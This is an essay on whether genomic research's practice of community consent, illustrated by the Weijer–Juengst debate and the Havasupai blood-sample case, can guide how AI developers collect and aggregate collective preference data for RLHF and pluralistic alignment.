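# Community consent in genomic research as a model for collecting collective preferences in AI alignment

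## What collective preferences are, and why genomic research offers a comparison

Community consent is permission for research from a body or process that represents a community, usually in addition to each participant's consent. One person's DNA sample also carries information about their relatives and the groups they belong to, who have no say if only that person consents. Genomic researchers, who study people's whole DNA, have therefore worked with community consent since the 1990s.

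AI developers collect a different kind of data from individuals, but it too has consequences for groups. They ask people which of two answers from a model is better, and they train models on the replies. If the model is for a particular community, such as a tribe, a profession or an online forum, someone has to find out what that community wants, and someone has to be entitled to speak for it. Genomic researchers have spent about three decades on similar problems. Whether their solutions apply to AI depends on what preference data contain and what a "collective preference" could be.

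### From a comparison to a trained model

Preference data are records of which model responses people judge better, or of what they say a response should do, and developers use them to train or test models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record as a prompt, the response a person preferred and the one they rejected. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), someone is panicking about a presentation the next day. One response tells them, rather bluntly, to practise and get some sleep, while the other opens with sympathy. An annotator, someone the developer recruits to judge responses, picks one, but the record does not include the reason for the choice. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they may favour an answer because it is long, or because it sounds confident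 when it is wrong.

Lambert describes the basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they tune the first model so that its responses score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but it remains the main tool for matters of style and judgment that nobody can check mechanically. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists feedback from other AI systems as another source of comparisons.

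The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives it about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. An option with a high score is therefore likely to beat the alternatives in this dataset, but it may not be good.

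The formula has no term for who is judging. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) spells out the assumption that all annotators are identical and share one scale, so that every comparison is an independent draw from the same distribution. If 100 people compare responses A and B, 60 of them might firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. Alternatively, all 100 might be close to indifferent, each with a 60% chance of picking A. The expected split is 60–40 in both cases, which gives the same gap of about 0.4 between the scores, although the first group disagrees and the second is only hesitant. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a more general result in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. When annotators differ, researchers cannot identify the underlying mixture of preferences from comparisons of two responses and need rankings of three or more.

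Tuning can then enlarge the majority. In the standard formulation that Raheja and Pochhi give, the ideal tuned model produces each response with a probability proportional to

(its probability before tuning) × exp(r/β)

where r is the response's score and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose the model was at first equally likely to give A or B, and the score gap is the 0.4 from above. With β at 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time. With β at 0.1 it gives A about 98% of the time, and as β shrinks towards zero, B disappears. Raheja and Pochhi cite work that names this end state preference collapse and finds that it falls hardest on groups with little presence in the data. So a three-fifths majority can become near-unanimity in the model's output, through a technical setting that nobody in the group has seen.

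Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and tune on the comparisons directly, but they face the same difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when annotators differ, Bradley–Terry learning acts as a hidden social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's rankings into one ranking for the group, and that direct preference optimisation inherits this rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want developers to choose the rule openly. They also want an answer to the prior question of which people do the judging. Developers have often recruited them through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk, which is convenient but has no particular connection to the people a model will affect.

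### Pluralistic alignment and its three targets

Pluralistic alignment aims to make models reflect differing human values instead of one averaged standard. Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and sorts them by how a model should handle disagreement. Its example question is whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

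A model could cover the range of views that people hold and can defend, which here might be broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change (Overton pluralism). It could follow a stated perspective, for instance by putting access for people with limited mobility first and reasoning consistently from there (steerable pluralism). Or it could match a population's distribution of answers, so that if 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers fall in those proportions (distributional pluralism). Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others, since a model can list all three views without reflecting how common each is.

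Any of these claims also needs to name a population, as Wu and Bodhwani show with a small calculation. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the overall figure is 50%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reproduces that 50% exactly. Anyone judging whether a developer has captured a community's preferences should probably keep this case in mind, because a model can fit the overall figure perfectly and still get every subgroup wrong.

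Most populations in this literature are not communities in the sense that matters for consent, where members recognise one another as belonging to the group. Wu and Bodhwani found 38 pairings of a target with a real population, of which 17 concerned countries or regions, 14 concerned subgroups that researchers define by social or demographic attributes, and 7 concerned a population taken as a whole. Most of these are better described as categories, in which an outsider groups people by a shared trait such as age or country. The difference matters because a category can have a distribution of answers without any way to discuss or act on them.

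All three targets also start from people's existing views. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A community might well accept a survey's description of its members' opinions and still object to a model that acts on them.

### Three senses of "collective preference"

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, argues that preference methods centre on individuals and run into trouble when developers use them to steer systems meant for groups. Li's example is a hospital. Nurses may put more weight on holistic care and patient advocacy, physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment, and a pooled dataset could blur the two even though both professions work under common ethical principles. That seems right as a complaint, but it leaves open what a developer should collect instead. "Collective preference", in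 the broad sense of what a community wants as a community, can refer to at least three things:

- a statistic over the members, such as a majority or a mean of their separate judgments (an aggregate preference);
- a verdict that the members reach by deliberating with one another;
- a decision by a body with authority to speak for them.

A survey, a discussion and a decision by elected representatives can each give a different answer to the same question. An imaginary allotment association with 40 plot-holders wants to know whether members should be free to light bonfires on Sundays. In a questionnaire, 24 members (60%) say yes and 16 say no. The association then holds a meeting, where a member with asthma describes what the smoke does to her and somebody else remarks that most people only want to get rid of hedge cuttings. By the end, nearly everyone supports buying a shared wood-chipper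 and having one big bonfire in November, an option that was not on the questionnaire. A week later the elected committee, which signs the lease and deals with the insurer, bans fires altogether because the insurance policy excludes them.

Suppose the association sets up a chatbot, and a new member asks it whether they can burn clippings on Sunday. A model trained on the questionnaire would tend to say yes, one trained on the outcome of the meeting would suggest using the chipper, and one that follows the committee would say no. The chatbot should clearly follow the committee's ruling here. But if the new member asks how people on the site feel about bonfires, the questionnaire is a much better guide than the ruling.

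No one sense of "collective preference" is always the right target for a developer, and each can go wrong in its own way. A questionnaire fixes the options in advance. The most confident speakers can decide the outcome of a meeting, and committees lose touch with their members. A statistic also depends on the rule used to calculate it. Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 rankings for which three standard counting rules produce three different winners.

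Ordinary RLHF produces a statistic about individual raters' preferences. If a developer uses that statistic to claim that a model reflects "what the community wants", the developer has switched to a different sense of collective preference without any further evidence.

### How genomic researchers obtain consent

Genomic research, like preference collection, starts from individuals. In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which dates from 1991 and covers research that federal agencies support. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes its two main requirements, informed consent and ethics review. Researchers must explain a study's purpose, procedures, risks, and benefits before a person agrees to take part. An institutional review board, a committee that examines the research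 plan, must also approve the study. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, waiving it does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver.

This arrangement is hard to apply to stored samples, because nobody knows when they are collected how later scientists will want to use them. A biobank keeps samples and data for many future studies. UK Biobank reports half a million participants in *The world’s most comprehensive biomedical dataset*. American researchers who wanted to use samples or data for a new purpose, known as secondary use, once had to go back to participants if the original consent form did not cover the new study, unless a review board waived consent or the researchers removed identifying details. A 2017 revision of the Common Rule added broad consent, a single agreement that covers many future uses not yet specified.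 The form must describe in general terms the kinds of research that may be done and the kinds of institution that may do it.

These rules leave groups exposed in two ways. First, the Common Rule applies to stored material only if researchers could readily tell whose it is, and it does not count a genome sequence without a name or address as identifiable. Removing a name gives the individual some protection but does not protect a group if the data still show which group the person came from. Second, according to eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. Those effects seem to include much of what a community might fear from a study.

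Partly for such reasons, some researchers and governments ask for collective consent as well as individual consent. Cohen, McWhirter and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples*, reviewed 186 papers and found several that call for both. They advise researchers to seek collective consent from a community's governing organisations before approaching individuals. Taiwan legally requires collective consent for research with its Indigenous peoples and, according to *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia*, for publishing the results. In these cases, the collective preference is a decision made by an authorised body, separate from the individuals' choices and not calculated from them.

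### Why one person's sample concerns other people

De Groot (2024), in *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information*, describes several ways a sample can reveal information about people other than the person who gave it. A participant tested for some conditions can learn that each sibling has a 50% chance of being affected too. Police can find a suspect through a distant cousin who let law enforcement search their commercial DNA results. And when a member of an Indigenous population joins a study, the findings may reveal something about the whole population. Genomics researchers in Uganda who were interviewed for *Community engagement in genetics and genomics research* gave much the same account, and one spoke of "an invisible network of interconnectedness" between people who share genes.

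De Groot compares this with online data. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, about 270,000 Facebook users agreed to share their data, but the collection extended to their friends and eventually covered 87 million people. In another case, a company studied the shopping habits of a small number of women who had told it they were pregnant. It found a general pattern and could then recognise pregnancy in customers who hadn't disclosed it.

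Preference data look more like the shopping case than like a genome. A reward model learns a pattern from the members who took part, and its scores then shape the responses that every other member receives. The consent of those who took part does not cover the rest. But members' preferences are much less closely linked than relatives' genes. People do not inherit preferences about chatbot answers with a known probability, and their preferences can change, unlike their DNA. A developer would have to measure how much one member's judgments reveal about the others in each community.

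De Groot's conclusion is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to borrow consent practices from genomics. De Groot proposes that bioethics should learn from data ethics, rather than the reverse, and that consent should lose its central place in many settings. De Groot would ask instead whether information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, with consent as one possible condition among several. On that view, adding community consent to individual consent may not solve the main problem.

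### The proposed parallel

Preference data, like genomic data, come from individuals and affect a group. This similarity suggests that a developer who builds for a community should borrow the steps genomic researchers take to protect communities. No study seems to have tested applying these steps as a whole to preference data. There is evidence for some parts of the approach, and the rest is argument by analogy.

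Community consent settles whether researchers may go ahead and on what terms, but not which responses the community prefers. A tribal council could approve a preference study that then reports only an average of paid annotators' preferences, and researchers could carefully poll members without anyone's approval. Genomic practice therefore offers more guidance on getting permission than on measuring preferences. Community consent may also have less legal support in AI, since the Common Rule ordinarily wouldn't cover a company that pays annotators from its own funds.

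The parallel has to hold on three matters, of which group harm is the most basic. Group harm is harm that research or its findings do to people because of a shared characteristic or affiliation, whether or not they took part. Experts interviewed for *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research* mostly had in mind findings that feed stereotypes about a population. Respondents in *An evaluation of the ethical-regulatory practices for genomic data sharing*, a Ugandan study, feared results that contradict what a family or community believes about itself and make people lose their place in it. Secondary use can also cause such harm, as happened to the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona when scientists took blood that members had given for diabetes research and used it for other purposes. Preference data would more often cause harm through a model's behaviour than through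 a published finding, for example if the model presents one faction's view as the community's own. It is an open question whether methods for foreseeing group harm from genomic research would also work for harm from preference data.

Representation is harder, because someone has to speak for the group and members disagree. *Cultivating Authentic Partnership* reports work with community experts on harm from biobank research. A key insight from its Indigenous and Pacific Islander group was the tension between the wishes of a community and those of individuals. Preference collection has the same tension, but it is less visible because the choice of annotators and the Bradley–Terry formula resolve it before anyone has raised it.

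UK Biobank lets participants withdraw, and scientists must sign a contract promising not to try to identify anyone before they can receive data. Control weakens once the data have been shared, however. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes the discovery in April 2026 that participants' data, without names, had been offered for sale in China. Preference records raise a further problem, because training turns them into small changes spread across a model's parameters, and deleting the records afterwards leaves those changes in place. Machine unlearning, a family of methods that try to remove the effect of particular training data without retraining from the start, might partly solve this problem. It could not settle whether the right to withdraw belongs to the member who made the judgments or to the community that allowed their collection.

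## Deciding whether a group can give consent

A community can consent only if someone can answer for it, and its consent protects people only if it covers those whom the research will affect. A tribe with a government may meet both conditions. Many of the groups that AI developers want to serve meet neither, and developers can go wrong by ignoring these conditions or by picking a convenient spokesperson. In the late 1990s, bioethicists worked out which protections suit which kinds of group, while a critic argued that geneticists who sought group permission were asking the wrong groups.

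### Which protections carry over

Much of the early guidance on protecting communities in research concerned aboriginal peoples. A team that included the bioethicists Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed this guidance in a project at the US National Institutes of Health. They found 17 declarations that together contained 23 different protections, which fell into five broad groups (NIH, 2000).

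The protections cover a whole study, from planning to publication. Mitchell and Happe (2000), in *Defining the Subject of Consent in DNA Research*, describe an early attempt at this kind of partnership, in which anthropologists at the University of Oklahoma sought consent from two Native American communities for research on diabetes and prostate cancer. The National Research Council's *Evaluating Human Genetic Diversity* (1997), written by a committee of American scientific advisers, recommends a similar approach. Going by these two accounts, a community could expect roughly the following:

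- While researchers are planning the study, community representatives comment on whom they will sample, how they will collect the samples and what the community will get in return. This happens before the researchers approach any individual.
- The community then decides by its own procedure. The Oklahoma team first surveyed people to learn how each community made decisions about health, and then held public meetings open to every tribal member.
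- During the study, a community review board gives feedback. The Oklahoma researchers also changed how they drew and stored blood, so as to respect religious beliefs.
- New research on stored samples needs the tribe's permission.
- Before publication, the review board reads the manuscripts. Some tribal councils have had the right to refuse publication altogether.

Most of these have a fairly obvious counterpart for preference data. A community could comment on the prompts before annotators see them, decide whether the records may train a second model, and check how the finished model describes the community. But a right to refuse is of little use if nobody has the authority to exercise it, so the list can't simply be applied to every group.

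Weijer's team thought that all 23 protections might suit a few other groups that are highly cohesive, such as the Amish. For less cohesive groups, such as Ashkenazi Jews, they thought some protections would work but saw substantial problems in applying the whole list. Mitchell and Happe describe how geneticists used samples that Jewish donors had given for Tay–Sachs screening to estimate that about 1% of Ashkenazi Jews carried a particular mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Nobody asked the community to take part until after the geneticists had published the figure. For a later study, thousands of Ashkenazi Jews around Washington volunteered, and the researchers planned community forums and education campaigns. Researchers can hold such forums even when a community has no governing body, but nobody who attends one can refuse on behalf of all Ashkenazi Jews.

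Weijer (2000), in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, sets out a general method in five steps:

1. Identify the characteristics of communities that matter for research.
2. Use them to sort communities into types. (The NIH team had seven.)
3. List the protections that a community could have.
4. Work out which characteristics each protection depends on.
5. Give each type of community the protections it can actually use.

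Depending on the community, the result is consent and consultation, consultation alone, or no added protections.

Researchers can hold a public meeting if they can reach the group's members and the members can talk to each other. Comments on a draft are useful only from people who know the group well enough to spot mistakes. Consent is the most demanding, because the group needs a body or procedure whose decisions its members accept, at least on this subject. The National Research Council describes seeking approval as "activating the process that the group uses to make collective decisions". If the group has no such process, researchers can still set up an advisory committee, and its advice may be very good, but the committee's agreement does not count as the group's consent.

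Group protections do not replace individual consent, according to *Appropriate Safeguards and Article 89 of the GDPR*, a review of international rules for biobanks and genetic research. A person whose group receives no added protections therefore still has the ordinary ones.

### Juengst's objection

Weijer's method starts from communities that people already recognise, but the bioethicist Eric Juengst argued that geneticists are often studying something other than such communities. In *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research: Conceptually Confusing, Morally Hazardous, and Practically Useless* (1998), he makes roughly those three criticisms of group permission, in that order.

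The confusion is about who the subjects are. Population geneticists are interested in demes, which the National Research Council defines as populations that breed largely among themselves. Researchers can't identify a deme before they begin, so they can't ask its permission in advance. Juengst adds that demes lack moral standing, presumably because a deme is only a pattern of ancestry, and people can belong to one without knowing it or sharing any aims with the other members. It is hard to say what would wrong a deme rather than the people in it.

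Geneticists could instead ask a recognised social group to stand in for the deme. Juengst accepts that social groups can have moral standing, but he sees the moral hazard in this substitution, because a finding about ancestry then becomes attached to a social identity. Mitchell and Happe quote his phrase for this, "reifying the deme", which means treating biological groups as real and sharply bounded when they are not. Sickle-cell screening in the United States in the 1970s shows the harm this can do. The programme targeted African Americans, although the disease affects many ethnic groups. Major airlines then grounded or fired employees found to be carriers, even though carriers were unlikely to become ill.

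Juengst also argues that permission would be useless because it can't prevent the harm. People who share a genetic marker live in many places and belong to several groups. If one community refuses, researchers can recruit its members' relatives elsewhere, and the findings will still apply to the community. *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about individuals. Someone who declines to take part because of a risk to their group is still exposed to that risk if other members agree.

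Juengst's companion article, *Group Identity and Human Diversity*, also raises practical questions. What would make a group's permission informed and voluntary? Would groups need a right to withdraw or to confidentiality? If groups have a say over population genetics, should they also have one over screening programmes, or over treatments tailored to their members?

Juengst would prefer geneticists to avoid targeting social groups where they can. The National Research Council describes one way to do this, by collecting random samples that nobody can trace to a person, a place or a population. Otherwise, Juengst says, individuals may have to protect the groups they care about, and scientists may have to warn them of this responsibility. That seems a lot to ask of individuals, since one person's refusal may change nothing.

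### Review without permission

Mitchell and Happe reply by citing the Oklahoma projects, where tribal leaders used their position to stress that social and environmental conditions mattered as much as genes for the tribe's health. If that is typical, talking to a group can weaken genetic stereotypes rather than reinforce them. But the evidence comes from two communities that both had tribal authorities and eventually agreed, so we can learn little from it about groups without leaders, or about whether a refusal would have protected anyone.

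*Involving Study Populations in the Review of Genetic Research* (Sharp and Foster, 2000) uses "community review" for anything from formal group consent to a consultation that only surveys possible risks. Consultation can reveal dangers that researchers would otherwise have missed, even if the group has no power to refuse the research. The group also doesn't have to match the deme (the local interbreeding population), because a social group that is a poor proxy for giving permission can still warn researchers about risks.

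This answers much of Juengst's argument, but not all of it. Researchers who consult people as members of a group still link the study to that group's name, so the risk of stereotyping remains. Sharp and Foster also note that most of the study populations researchers define contain many communities. In *What Community Review Can and Cannot Do*, Juengst welcomed their account of the different forms of review but suggested that researchers could help people create their own communities instead of trying to define "community" by criteria.

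The remaining dispute is about how much weight a group's refusal should have. The National Research Council wanted consultation wherever research could affect a group's social interests, but thought it "too extreme" to require both group and individual consent for collecting DNA. It would have let willing individuals take part after their community had refused, provided that researchers explained the community's objections to them. Some guidelines for Indigenous research give the community more control. The systematic review *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* describes some that tell researchers to seek consent first from a community leader or council of elders, and some that let only the community decide what information becomes public. For a tribe with a government, requiring the group's consent as well as the individual's seems right, because otherwise the tribe's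 refusal has little practical effect. The requirement is much less plausible for a group in which nobody has the authority to refuse on its behalf.

### Five groups that developers meet

Nobody seems to have applied this test to preference data, so the entries in the table are inferences from genomic practice.

| Group | Who could answer for it | Protections that seem possible | What to do where consent is not possible |
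|---|---|---|---|
| A tribe with a government | The government, through its own research review | The full list, including consent, control of later uses and review before publication | If the tribe has no procedure for this kind of study, ask its government how to proceed and wait. If it refuses, do not recruit members by another route |
| Speakers of a minority language | Usually nobody for all speakers | Consultation on prompts, dialects and recruitment; comments on the results | Consult several communities of speakers, and name those communities in any claim about the model |
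| An online forum with moderators | Moderators, within the powers that members accept | Consent to collection on the forum; open discussion of the plan; review of the results | Treat the moderators' approval as permission to recruit, and put the rest to the members |
| People with one diagnosis | Nobody; associations can answer for their own members | Consultation with associations and with patients outside them | Rely on individual consent, and publish the gaps in representation |
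| The adults of a country | The government on matters of law, but not on what adults prefer | Public notice; consultation with groups that a national average could misrepresent | Rely on individual consent and independent review, and do not describe a sample as the country's agreement |

The tribe is the easiest case to assess because some tribal organisations already run demanding reviews. *Self-Determination in Health Research* describes the one at Southcentral Foundation, an Alaska Native health organisation. After administrative and scientific checks, a proposal goes to a committee of twelve health system leaders, then to an executive committee of four board members, and finally to the seven-member board. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether the research fits the organisation's values and priorities, and how it could help or harm Alaska Native people. A developer could probably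 submit a preference study to a process like this with few changes.

A developer may be tempted to recruit a group's members without consulting its government. *Community Consent* (McNealy and Doerr, 2024) reports that in 2018 critics attacked All of Us, a large American health research programme, for recruiting in cities with many Native American residents without consulting tribes. A developer could do the same by filtering annotators on a crowdwork platform by ethnicity, and the tribal government might never hear about it.

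A question can be unacceptable even when a tribe has fully consented. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* notes that in some communities a member may have a duty to keep certain knowledge secret, even from others in the community. An annotator asked which of two answers better explains a ceremony could be unable to respond without breaking that duty, which is a good reason to let the community see the prompts first.

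A shared language is a weaker basis for consent than it looks. The National Research Council gives the example of the Nakanai of New Britain, an island in Papua New Guinea. People in the Rabaul area who traded with the Nakanai gave them that name, and they now use it themselves. But it covers several groups of villages with different languages and histories, and people identify themselves to one another by village and clan. Someone who collected "Nakanai preferences" would have combined the preferences of several communities. The Council suggests interviewing many people about how a population divides itself up, rather than relying on one or two sources. For a developer, that probably means talking to speakers in several places before deciding whose preferences the dataset represents.

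A forum's moderators are somewhat like a government, since members can see who they are and mostly accept that they can remove posts or ban people. But that authority doesn't entitle them to let a company train a model on members' judgments. Unless the forum's rules give them that power, their approval only settles whether the developer may recruit there. Consulting members is unusually easy, however, because the developer can post the whole plan and everyone can read the objections. Members could also vote to let the moderators decide such requests, which would give the forum a procedure for consent. This is close to what Juengst had in mind when he suggested letting people construct their own communities. Permission matters even more if the developer wants to predict the forum's preferences from old posts, because then no member would need to take part.

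People who share a diagnosis are often scattered, and many have never met another patient. McNealy and Doerr list such groups among those that may have no recognised leadership. They advise researchers to investigate who can best represent the group, and to acknowledge in print if representing it is impracticable or impossible. Researchers can naturally start with patient associations, but people who join one may differ from those who don't. Some patients would rather not be identified with their diagnosis at all, and an association can't waive that objection for them. Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, point out that research can harm people by placing them in a group they feel no attachment to or don't want to be publicly connected with.

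The adults of a country are a harder case because their formal institutions, which may include elections, a legislature and a register of voters, are better than those of any other group on the list. But a government's authority to make laws doesn't extend to saying which chatbot answers its citizens like. The National Research Council also warns that central governments can exaggerate how alike their people are, for instance by discounting minorities' claims to be a people. According to *Human Rights Research and Ethics Review*, ethics committees are unlikely to be independent where a government persecutes particular populations and punishes criticism, and relying on them can put participants at risk. Researchers may then need to work with the affected communities directly.

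Four of the five groups can currently offer no more than consultation, except that the forum also controls its own site. Consultation has a discouraging record in AI. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) examines several projects that gathered values or preferences from a wider range of people, and concludes that participants in all of them gave input but had no power over the final model. In one, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for Anthropic's models. The company acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own, but it adopted only one of the public's principles. The Oklahoma communities did much better, because the researchers negotiated over each objection and committed themselves to the results. A developer who can't obtain consent could still promise in advance to answer every objection in writing and to say which ones changed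 the plan.

### When the developer defines the group

Preference research largely avoids Juengst's mismatch when a developer builds a model for a community that defines itself. Geneticists who ask a tribe for permission may really be studying a deme that extends beyond it. But if a developer wants to know what the members of a forum prefer, those members are the population of interest.

Developers lose this advantage when they start from demographic labels. Of the projects Peter and Devlin discuss, one recruited 1,500 English speakers, another is surveying about 15,000 people in five countries, and a third paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts. Two of the projects gave little information about participants beyond their location or native language. Developers who use such labels as proxies hope that people who share a country or language also share enough preferences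 to be worth modelling together, but nobody can check this until the data are in. The moral hazard also returns. Peter and Devlin describe models that reduce complex identities to rigid stereotypes, which they call "reification", the same charge Juengst made against geneticists.

Unlike in Juengst's case, a label usually contains real communities, even if it isn't one itself, so the developer has people to consult. Waeiss and colleagues caution that blanket calls for community engagement can entrench badly chosen population labels, and that they place extra work on the people consulted. It would be better to choose the label carefully first, and sometimes to drop it.

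Juengst's objection applies closely to clusters found in the data. Suppose 1,000 people compare responses, and 400 of them speak a minority language. The developer groups all 1,000 by their choices and finds a cluster of 200 who consistently prefer formal answers. Because 140 of those 200 (70%) speak the minority language, the developer might name the cluster after the language and ask a language association to approve the cluster's use. But the association has no claim to represent the 60 people in the cluster who don't speak the language. The label would also imply that the other 260 speakers (65% of the 400) prefer formal answers, though their choices put them outside the cluster.

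As with a deme, nobody could consult the cluster before the analysis identified it, and its members don't know they belong to it. The cluster is in one respect an even worse candidate for consent, because it may disappear if the developer changes the prompts or asks the software for four groups instead of three. A deme depends on who has had children with whom, regardless of what the geneticist does.

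Juengst's later work suggests that the individual annotators aren't the only people whose interests are at stake. *Do Groups Have Moral Standing in Unregulated mHealth Research*, which he wrote with Joon-Ho Yu, concerns health research that uses phones and similar devices. It argues that groups do have moral standing in such research, and that their interests matter wherever research is designed to support generalisations about people beyond those who gave the data. A developer who trains a model for "users who like formal answers" is certainly generalising beyond the annotators. The paper doesn't quite retract Juengst's 1998 position, which denied standing to demes but not to social groups.

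So there may be interests to protect but no group to ask. In that case, Waeiss and colleagues would put the main responsibility on the researchers. They describe a review at Stanford University in which faculty experts help applicants foresee harms and commit to ways of reducing them before the university releases research funding. A developer could arrange a similar review and tell annotators at the start that the analysis may sort them into groups. Once clusters appear, the developer could describe them by the choices that define them ("prefers formal answers") without naming any community. It could also show annotators which cluster they are in and give them a way to contact one another. Most would probably ignore the offer, but if some organised, the developer would have a group to consult.

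## Assessing harm to the group before collecting data

Anyone who speaks for a community, or reviews a project because nobody can speak for the community, needs to know how the project might affect the community's members. Research on the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, showed geneticists how hard these effects are to foresee. The researchers had the tribal council's agreement and at least some donors' signatures, but the tribe still came to see the research as a betrayal.

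### What happened to the Havasupai samples

In 1989 members of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help with diabetes. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) reports that the disease affected 45% of the men and 50% of the women. Martin recruited the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia in the tribe, but he told her that the Havasupai would not be interested. The project he described to the tribal council was only about diabetes and had three parts: classes on nutrition, blood tests to find people who had the disease or were at risk, and a search for genes linked to it.

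The council agreed, and the team began drawing blood in the summer of 1990. The consent form said the research would "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", a much broader purpose than the council had heard. According to the New York Times report in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010), Markow said she had kept the form simple because English was a second language for many Havasupai and few had finished high school. But the staff who collected the blood mostly talked about diabetes, so donors who relied on their explanation would have had a much narrower idea of the research than the form gave.

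Accounts disagree about how many people gave blood and whether they signed a consent form. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (Credo and Ingram, 2021) reports about 400 donors, all of whom signed. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) counts about 100 people in 1990 and about 130 between 1991 and 1994, and says the researchers sought no written consent. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* gives roughly 100 donors for the whole period. The figure of 400 probably refers to samples rather than people, because the tribe alleges that researchers took nearly 400 samples from more than 180 donors, according to *Informed consent process at center of another suit*, a trade report published in Clinical Trials Administrator at the time of the lawsuit.

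On consent, Drabiak-Syed has the most detailed version, which draws on an investigation that the university and the tribe commissioned together. Investigators found over 100 written forms from 1990. After that there was only oral consent, because the student who took over the collection noticed that people were reluctant to sign documents. (Markow maintained that he had collected forms and that they had gone missing when she moved to another university.)

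The search for a diabetes gene found little. The Havasupai did not share a variant that other researchers had linked to diabetes among the Pima, another tribe. But Markow had also planned to study schizophrenia from the start. According to Drabiak-Syed, the first Havasupai project that the university's ethics board approved was a schizophrenia study, and by then the team had been drawing blood for a summer. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports instead that the board approved studies of both diseases. Other scientists later used the samples to study inbreeding and ancient migration. Of the 23 papers and dissertations that used the samples, 15 concerned schizophrenia, inbreeding or migration, and only eight concerned diabetes.

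The tribe found out by chance in 2003. Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student who had given blood, to a doctoral presentation that turned out to rely on her tribe's samples. She asked the speaker whether he had permission to use them. He had assumed Markow had obtained it. The tribe then banned the university's employees from its land.

Members of the tribe and the tribe itself sued in 2004. A federal judge dismissed several of the members' claims, reasoning that they had known their blood was being drawn, so their consent to that contact stood even if somebody had obtained it by fraud. A state court later ruled against both the members and the tribe because it concluded that they had not complied with Arizona's rules on giving notice of a claim (Johnsen, 2008, *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents*). An appeals court revived the cases in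 November 2008.

In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, after spending $1.7 million on the litigation. It agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, far less than the $60 million that Kabata says the tribe had sought. It also agreed to return the 151 remaining samples and the research documents, list every institution that had received blood, and help the tribe with health care and education. Members travelled to the campus and sang in Havasupai when they saw the samples. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, point out that the settlement left a difficult question open for genetic research, because no court had decided whether the consent form covered the later studies. Markow maintained that it did.

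### Stigma, origins and trust

The Havasupai objected to several things at once, and it helps to take them apart because they call for different precautions.

Some of the research attached an unwelcome label to the whole tribe. In a 1991 grant application, Markow wrote that 7% of the Havasupai had schizophrenia, against 1% in other populations, and that every case was among the descendants of one nineteenth-century medicine man. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services for the tribe knew of no diagnostic study that could have produced the 7% figure. The work on inbreeding caused offence for a reason outsiders were unlikely to guess. Tilousi explained that the Havasupai believe a person who inbreeds will cause the death of a close relative.

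The migration research did a different kind of damage, whether or not its finding was correct. It suggested that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, whereas the tribe's traditional stories say that it originated in the canyon and is the canyon's guardian. Some members already knew the scientific account, but Rex Tilousi, one of the tribe's older members, said it was confusing to hear it when "your own blood says so", and that it hurt the elders who told the stories to children. The tribe's vice chairman worried about its sovereign rights, which the tribe bases on having come from the canyon.

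The breach of trust would have occurred even if the later studies had found nothing. Floranda Uqualla, who had encouraged others to give blood by telling them it might lead to a cure, said afterwards that she had let her people down. The effects also spread beyond the Havasupai. Credo and Ingram describe the case as an example of what other tribes feared from outside researchers, and report that many still refuse to take part in genetic studies.

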